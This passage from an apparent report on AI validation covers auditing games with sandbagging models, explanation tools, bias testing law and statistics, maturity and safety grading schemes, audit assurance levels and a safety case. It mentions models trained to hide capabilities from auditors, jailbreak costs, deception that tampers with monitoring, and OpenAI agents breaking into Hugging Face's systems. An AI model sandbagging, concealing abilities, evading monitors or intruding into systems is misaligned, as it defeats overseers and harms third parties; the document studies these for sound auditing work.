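| Sandbagging, second phase (80 person-hours) | Permission to train the models on up to 16 example answers | 2 of 5 classified correctly |

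In the first phase, the auditors wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 of the five models correctly on average. The auditors' probes correctly flagged the other sandbagger across many tasks, but the double negatives caused false alarms, and the auditors struggled to decide when to trust the results. Training worked better. A single correct example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, though it also improved some harmless models.

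The first team deliberately made the game hard by training its models to defeat the auditors. The game had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. But it does show why a probe needs testing on models that lack the behavior it is meant to detect before anyone treats a positive result as evidence.

AI agents now do some of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that examined a model's internals, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed the guess by questioning the model. *AuditBench* (2026) helps measure how much an agent's tools contribute. It provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and an agent that can investigate them with different sets of tools. A tool that doesn't help the agent find more of these behaviours adds nothing to the audit, even if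 its output is interesting.

In *Would This Change Your Answer* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested activation-reading tools on unexpected model behaviour from real use. They edited prompts to find which details had caused each behaviour, and asked agents to predict the results of the edits. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes did well and these tools didn't, most likely because the probes looked for one known influence, while the agents had to explain behaviour whose cause nobody had planted. Adebayo's participants similarly struggled with unknown shortcuts. Explanation methods are currently more useful for checking a suspicion than for forming one, although the COVID-19 study shows that skilled investigators can sometimes use them for both.

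### What regulators ask for

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that gave American banks guidance on validating models. The new guidance divides validation into three parts: whether the model's design makes sense, whether its predictions match what happened, and whether it keeps working. Under the first part, it mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as alternatives when a model's theory is hard to evaluate.

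A bank that produces SHAP charts has therefore covered only one option within one part of validation. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough influence to get the model changed. SHAP charts can't replace these experts, though they can give them something to question.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agents, but KPMG's *Model risk management* reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about them.

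Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its limits and its tested accuracy, and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. The article doesn't prescribe a method. Article 15 sets separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, so a provider can't meet those by supplying an explanation. Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

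The FDA has asked for medical AI software whose logic clinicians can review. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors, which is the hope behind such requests, and found little evidence that they do. Patients and applicants may still deserve reasons for a decision, even if those reasons don't make the system more accurate. But a regulator that wants to reduce errors should ask for evidence that users catch more of them.

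### When an explanation adds evidence

Having an explanation tool is very weak evidence that a company validates its systems well. SHAP is free, and an engineer can run it in an afternoon on a model that nobody has tested. An explanation can count as evidence only if it would have looked different had the model been faulty. The Guided BackProp maps in the original experiment fail this test because they looked much the same for a network that had learned nothing. The LIME charts also fail it because they did not reveal the model's racist rule.

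The marker experiment on chest X-rays is a good pattern to follow. A tester can use it with any of the methods:

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction that could fail, such as "replacing this letter will raise the score".
2. Make the change on new cases, and make a similar change that shouldn't matter, for comparison.
3. If the prediction holds and the cause is a fault, repair the model and repeat the test.

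For a scorecard, the prediction might be that removing the points for "home improvement" won't make the lender's forecasts less accurate. If a chatbot says it refused a request because the user named a victim, a tester can remove the name and ask again. Karvonen and colleagues use such edits to judge explanations of a language model's behaviour.

In each case, most of the evidence comes from the experiment. The explanation helps testers choose which experiment to run. This is valuable when a picture has thousands of pixels or a prompt has hundreds of details. A successful prediction is also evidence only about the feature the tester changed. If covering the letters on an X-ray doesn't change the model's output, the model doesn't depend on the letters, but it may still depend on how the patient was standing.

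Testing whether explanations help users requires a separate trial, in which people work with sound and faulty models, with and without the explanations. A hospital buying X-ray software can ask the vendor whether it has run one. It can also ask for an example of a fault that the explanation maps revealed, the experiment that confirmed it, and the model's accuracy at other hospitals before and after the fix. A vendor that can answer these questions well has used its maps as part of validation, but one that can only show more maps may have added them for product demonstrations.

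## Can bias testing count as evidence of sound validation?

Bias testing measures whether a system's errors, decisions or treatment differ between groups of people. Comparing decisions this way can expose a racist rule that an explanation of the system would hide. Employers in New York City must publish the results of these tests for some hiring software, and vendors elsewhere may offer them as a sign of quality. Buyers need to know which measure the testers used, because the same system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

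### Measuring fairness

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the job interview or the loan. American regulators compare selection rates between groups with an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, regulators generally treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If hiring software advances 60% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 0.5, which fails. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

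The rule doesn't account for how many people applied. Suppose 20 men and five women apply, and ten of the men advance. If two women advance, the ratio is 0.8 and the software passes, but if only one does, the ratio drops to 0.4. The rule can also make a large difference look small. Software that advances 98% of men and 90% of women passes with a ratio of 0.92, even though it rejects women five times as often.

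The ratio also does not show whether the software picks good candidates. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that a question under American civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and that the Trump administration is attacking that part of the law. Software that picked names at random would have a ratio close to 1 over many applicants, but employers should not consider it validated.

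Testers calculate error rates for each group by comparing the system's answers with what happened. The error rates are the false positive rate among people without a condition and the false negative rate among people with it.

A model is calibrated if its risk scores match how often the outcome occurs. If a lender's model is calibrated for both men and women, about 20% of the men and about 20% of the women it scores at a 20% risk of default will default. For a system that only answers yes or no, a similar check uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the system's flags that are correct.

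### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software labelled about 45% of black defendants as higher risk but only about 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides could be right, because a system can't in general satisfy all the usual fairness criteria at once when groups reoffend at different rates.

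The reason is arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate, then

FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · (1−FNR)

Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.7 and a false-negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
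| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | About 13% |

An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the other group, although a flag is right 70% of the time in both groups (the PPV). The developer could make the false-positive rates equal, but then the PPV or the false-negative rate would have to differ between the groups. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no false positives.

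A vendor can therefore choose the measure that makes its product look best and report it truthfully. Testers should choose the measure before they see the results, and base the choice on which mistake does the most harm. They would compare false-positive rates when the worst mistake is wrongly keeping someone in jail, and false-negative rates when it is missing a treatable illness.

The base rate may be wrong. Court records contain arrests and convictions, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often even if they commit no more crime. That mistake would affect every error rate in the table.

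### Faults that bias tests have found

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that the test would include many darker-skinned women. IBM's software misclassified about 12% of the faces overall, but its error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men.

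*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the three companies had released new versions. It also added Amazon and Kairos to the audit.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit improved greatly, while the two added in the follow-up did about as badly as the others had at first. Everyone in the industry could have read the first audit, so this difference suggests that public embarrassment helped. But the follow-up used the same photographs, so some of the improvement may have come from tuning the software to them, and testing with new faces would have shown whether it did.

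*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that chose patients for a programme of extra care, and found a fault that a check of the system's accuracy would have missed. The software predicted each patient's costs about equally well for black and white patients. But black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software gave them lower scores.

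At the score that qualified patients automatically, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Correcting the gap would have raised the black share of automatically qualified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced the excess illness among black patients by 84%.

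The fault was in the choice to predict cost as a stand-in for need, and every test against cost would have confirmed that the software worked. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they could measure sickness directly from medical records. In a bias report, testers should therefore state what the system predicts, what its users want to know, and how they checked that the two match.

### How a bias test can mislead

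A test may include too few people from a group to give a reliable result for that group. If a skin-cancer detector makes no mistakes on 30 patients with dark skin, its true error rate for them could still plausibly be 10%, so reporting "no errors" would be accurate but nearly useless.

Testing one attribute at a time can also hide a problem. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job:

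| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 | 20 | 40% |
| White applicants | 20 | 60 | 40% |
| Both races | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1 for race and for sex, but a black woman has a third of a black man's chance. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this "fairness gerrymandering". Testing combinations of characteristics can reveal it, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, five age bands and whether someone has a disability make 140 groups, many of them tiny. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a large collection of subgroups for unfairness is computationally hard in the worst case, though they built a method that worked on real data.

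Schrouff and colleagues (2022) studied models that classified skin conditions from photographs and made predictions from hospital records, and found that fairness at one site didn't reliably carry over to new sites. Available remedies mostly assume that only one thing changes between sites, such as the share of older patients, but real hospitals differ in several ways at once. A hospital should therefore repeat the bias test on its own patients, just as it should repeat the accuracy test.

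Generative models are harder to test because they often write text that a person then uses to make a decision. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) asked five small language models to summarise 250 invented résumés for a social-work job. Each résumé had four versions, identical except for a name and email address suggesting a white, black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. They scored the summaries with a standard measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and the scores differed by at most 0.02 between groups for every model. By that measure, all five models were fair and Llama-2-7B wrote the best summaries.

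The researchers then used another model to simulate the hiring manager. It chose white applicants for interview at a rate about 5% higher than black or Hispanic ones when given Llama-2-7B's summaries. The gap was under 2% with Gemma-2-2B's. A simulated manager can't show how a real one would choose, and all these models are old. But the example shows why a test should include the decision that the text affects. Measuring the summaries' tone and length, and how often they mentioned qualities such as reliability, would also have pointed to Gemma-2-2B as the fairer choice.

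Zollo and colleagues also had seven language models each write 1,000 questions that might provoke offensive remarks about women, then put the questions to four chatbots. Across the whole set, Llama3-8B clearly did worst. A developer who used only Mistral-7B's questions would have concluded that Llama3-8B was the fairest of the four. In a separate experiment, Gemma-2-9B seemed less biased than the smaller Gemma model when the test was a single question, but more biased when the question came after an ordinary conversation about mathematics or health.

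Users can also change the result by adjusting a model's settings. When the guidance scale of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 was set to 3, its pictures of women from four ethnic groups were about equally sexualised, according to an automated classifier. At 7 and above, the pictures of Latina women were far more sexualised than the rest.

With so many choices, a company can keep testing until it gets a result it likes. Researchers call this "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking. An engineer can do it without realising it, by trying several question sets and keeping the one that "works best". Zollo and colleagues recommend using several methods together and publishing the code, questions and models behind them. A developer that reports results for all seven question sets has much less room to mislead than one that reports a single score.

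### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools without an independent bias audit from the past year. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

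New York City's rules bar anyone who helped build or distribute the tool, or who has a financial interest in its vendor or user, from auditing it, according to the rule text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. But the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

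Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer whose software has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure, keep using the software and still comply, though other discrimination laws apply. The law also doesn't require auditors to check whether the software predicts job performance.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use, and because outsiders can't check that decision, they can't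 tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. The paper calls this situation "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad audit results, which could help someone sue them for discrimination. A year of maximum daily fines for one violation comes to $547,500, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the software is fair or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

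Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results and made it impossible to compare the two.

Many audits also lacked information on some applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that including these applicants could often turn a pass into a failure. Suppose 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants didn't give their sex, and only 20 of them advanced. If all 200 were women, the women's rate would fall to 200 in 600 and the ratio to 0.67. Readers of an audit that omits these 200 applicants wouldn't know that this extreme case was possible.

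The law firm Seyfarth says auditors may also exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and report the group's numbers. In an audit of 1,000 applicants, this avoids calculating a ratio from fewer than 20 people, but in an audit of 100,000, it could exclude a group of nearly 2,000, which is large enough to analyze. A minimum number of people would have made more sense than a percentage.

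Using the median as the cutoff is another weakness. An employer may interview only the top 5% of applicants, and nearly all of them could be men even if men and women score above the median equally often.

### Enforcement, and what other states have done

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review couldn't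 find employers that had published nothing.

The department depended mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals matter more than the improvements to the hotline, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to call.

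The department has since become more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis. His early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But in August the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet, and warned employers not to mistake that for safety.

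Colorado has moved away from compulsory testing. Its 2024 AI Act would have required reasonable care from developers and users of high-risk systems, as well as annual impact assessments, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops both requirements but retains duties to inform people and keep records. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) adds that the new law removes many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

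*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that, from 1 January 2027, the new law requires an organisation to tell people when it uses software that materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must also describe the software's part in it, and the person can ask how to correct wrong personal data. Such a notice may help one applicant fix an error, but it can't show whether the software rejects women twice as often as men.

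The start date could still change. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law, and Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the company may ask a court to block enforcement once the state adopts its final rules. The October draft kept the January date. The attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026) criticises the promise as non-binding in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce.

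Connecticut's framework, by contrast, is derived from laws such as New York's and starts in October 2027. California's civil rights rules don't require a bias audit, but Amundsen Davis' *AI in Employment Related Decisions* says regulators will consider bias testing when they decide whether an employer did enough to prevent discrimination. California's approach seems the most promising for validation, because an employer has to persuade regulators that its test was sound, and a document on a website may not be enough.

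### What a passed test is worth

A good bias test can show that a system treated the groups in the test similarly, by a stated measure, on a particular dataset. That is real evidence, since IBM's face software would have failed such a test. But the test doesn't show that the system predicts the right thing or that it is accurate, since a system that picked names at random could also pass.

A passed test is weaker evidence about the organisation. An employer that posts a New York bias audit has shown only that it commissioned one. The audit is stronger evidence if the employer chose the measure in advance, counted the applicants with missing data, checked whether the tool predicts job performance, and can show what it changed because of the results. An organisation that publishes a bad result and a successful repair may well validate its systems better than one that has published only passes.

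Some researchers would give bias tests more credit, on the grounds that testing subgroups is itself a robustness test. Groups differ in their data much as hospitals do, and WILDS, the collection of real-world datasets described earlier, scores some of its tasks by the worst-performing group. The argument has a simple mathematical basis:

overall accuracy = sum of (each group's share of users × accuracy for that group)

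Overall accuracy can't fall below the accuracy for the worst group, no matter how the mix of users changes. IBM's first system was right about 88% of the time on the test photographs, but only 65% of the time for darker-skinned women. A customer whose users were mostly darker-skinned women would have got accuracy close to 65%, and would have known to expect this from a subgroup test.

They are right about changes in who uses a system, but the guarantee holds only if accuracy within each group stays the same. A new camera or an attacker could lower accuracy in every group. An undefended image classifier that gets every attacked picture wrong still treats all groups equally. A credit model can approve men and women at the same rate and still be easy for applicants to fool.

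Attacks may also succeed more often for some groups than others. Nanda and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers can be easier to fool with pictures of people from certain groups, even when the difference doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy. Testers can check for this by running the same attack on each group's data and reporting the accuracy of the group with the lowest accuracy under attack.

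## How can an outsider judge how mature an organisation's validation is?

A bank that wants to buy loan-screening software usually can't attack it or test it on each group of applicants before signing the contract. Instead, the bank gets a statement that the software "was red-teamed", a score, or a certificate. Any of these can be accurate without showing whether the vendor would have found a serious fault.

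Companies tend to report the activities that take the least effort. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of public disclosures from 2022 in which 76% of large companies reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or public advocacy on AI. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents.

Even a long list of real tests may be weak evidence if the tests overlap. Suppose a vendor truthfully advertises ten tests, each with a 20% chance of finding a particular fault in the software. All ten would miss the fault about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) if they were independent, but could miss it 80% of the time if they were versions of the same test.

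An outsider therefore has to return to the four questions about validation maturity: whether the tests could have produced unfavourable results, whether the testers were free to report what they found, whether the results informed a decision, and whether someone keeps the evidence up to date. Several published schemes are meant to help, but they measure quite different things.

### Scoring the process

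A maturity model describes stages of progress so that an organisation can see how far it has come. Dotan and colleagues built theirs on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST. It has 60 statements, such as one that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias. A rater gives each statement a low, medium or high mark for three things:

- coverage, or how much of NIST's advice the work includes
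- "robustness", which here means that the work is regular, properly staffed and able to adapt, and has nothing to do with resisting attacks
- input diversity, or how many kinds of people inside and outside the company contribute

A low rating counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. A total of nine points gives the top score of 5, eight gives 4, six or seven gives 3, and lower totals give 2 or 1. Raters must also give the evidence behind each score, which is more useful to an outsider than the score itself.

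By design, the model scores what a company does, not the results. A company that found severe bias every quarter, recorded it carefully and sold the product anyway could get a 5 for that statement, though it should lose marks on the statements about managing risk. Dotan and colleagues accept that companies could use high scores for "ethics washing", and they expect different raters to give very different scores. They had not yet tried the model on a wide range of companies, so nobody knows whether a high score predicts fewer failures.

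OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, has a similar scheme with eight domains and three levels, as Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* explains. Centraleyes' *OWASP AIMA* describes the scheme as a self-assessment, so a vendor's claim to have reached Level 3 is only its own judgement unless it also publishes the evidence or lets someone else check it.

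### Checking what a report leaves out

Reporting standards are less demanding. They list what readers need to know before they can judge a test, but don't rate the company. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has 28 criteria for reporting tests of what a model knows about chemical and biological threats. The criteria cover the number of questions, the exact model version, how experts scored on the same test, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

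Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on three leading models from spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full description of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or an account of what would have proved its conclusions wrong. Practice has changed since then, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra printed a threshold beside each biology score.

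Missing details can change what a result means. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which each question had one right answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every right answer, and on that o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest.

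STREAM would help an outsider answer the first of the four questions, because a developer that states in advance what would prove it wrong has run a test it could fail. But this version of the standard leaves out red-teaming, and a detailed report can still describe very poor results.

### Grading companies and safeguards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts reviewed public documents and the companies' survey answers, then gave each company a grade in six areas. They could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

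The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Some indicators also have little to do with testing, such as whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

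The index allows a rough check on whether such grades predict how well models resist jailbreaking. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and in late July *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported how hard four companies' models were to jailbreak.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Grade for risk assessment | Average cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
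| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | None found |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | None found |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | $278 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | $58 |

The overall scores put the companies in the right order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ranking of the four companies would be right one time in 12. The index also includes earlier benchmark results on resistance to misuse, which may explain the correct order. The grades for risk assessment, the area closest to validation, didn't distinguish Google DeepMind from the two companies whose models held up.

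The reviewers' comments are probably more useful to an outsider than the grades. They want OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and they find it unclear who at Google DeepMind could block a release without the executives' agreement. Both points concern whether test results inform decisions.

The index grades companies, whereas *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes rating each product. GovAI points out that a developer may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms, so a single rating for the model would mislead. It wants developers to report how easily people can bypass the safeguards, what the model does once they have, how often the safeguards block harmless requests, and how the safeguards will tighten as models become more capable.

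GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine these results with access controls and monitoring to show which kinds of attacker a product can withstand. The method of combining them matters because a simple average would let excellent monitoring make up for a filter that anyone can bypass, which is reasonable only if the monitors would catch the attacker in time. The levels are still an outline, so they can't yet be checked against any product's record.

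### How far to trust an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a finding, not how well the company did. After a very thorough audit, an auditor could conclude with great confidence that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could find | What it could miss | Rough cost |
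|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly through the model's interface | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Careless practice, cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample | $1 million or more |
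| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to models and decisions | Most concealment | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with inspections of hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues want leading models to meet at least AAL-1, and the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra were too short even for AAL-1. Staff from Apollo and METR, which would be natural candidates to carry out such audits, contributed to the paper, but the distinctions in the table are useful whoever does the work.

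Under the levels, a company's evidence can also go out of date. An audit would name the model version and safeguards it covered, and its conclusion would lapse when those changed. A bank can apply the same rule to any certificate by asking which version it covers.

### Explanations and bias tests in each scheme

Explanations and bias tests are limited evidence of good validation, and the schemes differ in how much they count.

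| Scheme | Who rates | Explainability | Bias testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotan and colleagues | The company or an outsider | Part of measuring risk, following NIST | Its own statement under measuring risk |
| OWASP | The company | "Responsible AI", as transparency | "Responsible AI", as fairness |
| STREAM | Anyone with the report | Not covered | Not covered |
| Future of Life Institute | Seven experts | Credit for publishing research on it | Included in some benchmark scores |
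| GovAI | Not settled | Outside its subject | Outside its subject |
| Brundage and colleagues | Outside auditors | A tool for auditors, mainly at higher levels | Not one of the four named types of risk |

OWASP puts testing in a separate domain called "Verification", so a vendor could score well for fairness because of its policies while its testing is poor. Brundage and colleagues use explanation methods to investigate problems such as a model hiding its abilities. This use fits the evidence better than giving an organisation credit for having explanation methods. But their scheme was designed for general-purpose models, and a bank would need to add bias testing, perhaps under the scheme's heading of unintended behaviour.

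### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that some AI developers have begun to explore similar documents for their safeguards.

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its chatbot won't help a novice make a biological weapon. The argument might rest on four claims:

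1. Tests of a version without safeguards have shown what dangerous help the model could give.
2. An attacker with a stated budget can't reliably get that help from the finished product.
3. If someone does find a way, the company will notice and block it before they can finish.
4. The product on sale is the one that the testers attacked.

Red-team results bear mainly on the second claim. A single universal jailbreak found within the budget would refute it. The third claim needs evidence from monitoring, and the fourth needs version records. Separating the claims this way stops a developer from presenting a good red-team report as proof of the others.

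Doubts about the individual claims also add up. If a reader is 95% confident in each of the four claims, and the claims could fail independently, the chance that all four hold is about 81% (0.95⁴).

The developer writes the case for its own product, so it has an incentive to leave out unfavourable evidence. Auditors at AAL-2 would read the unredacted version and check most or all of it. A red team could usefully test the argument as well as the model, for example by asking what happens if an attacker has twice the stated budget.

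### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

An evaluator's fee shouldn't depend on the result, but that isn't enough, because the evaluator may still hope for next year's contract. Independence rules in other fields often treat a client as a concern once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below those limits with so few leading developers to audit. They want the field to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited companies.

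The company can also influence the result through the contract. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that share private information usually negotiate confidential terms case by case, and can have a large say in an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Sometimes outsiders aren't told who the evaluator was. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors do.

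Evaluators with more independence tend to have less access. The Future of Life Institute can publish any grade it likes but sees only what companies disclose. An evaluator working inside a company sees far more, but needs the company's permission and its staff's help.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how much can depend on such staff. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation and that Balesni also took part.

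ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter adds that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people outside.

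Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate work. Korbak and colleagues also worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. If so, evaluators will get more cautious answers, whatever the reason for the dismissals. An outsider should ask whether a company has written rules on what its staff may tell evaluators, because clear rules protect both the company's secrets and the employee who answers a question.

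On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Mowshowitz hopes it is a first step towards that access.

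### Checking claims without full access

Some checks reveal little of what a company wants to keep secret. For example, an auditor can ask for a complete list of test runs and inspect a random sample without seeing the rest. If the company has misreported 5% of the runs, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one misreported run (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

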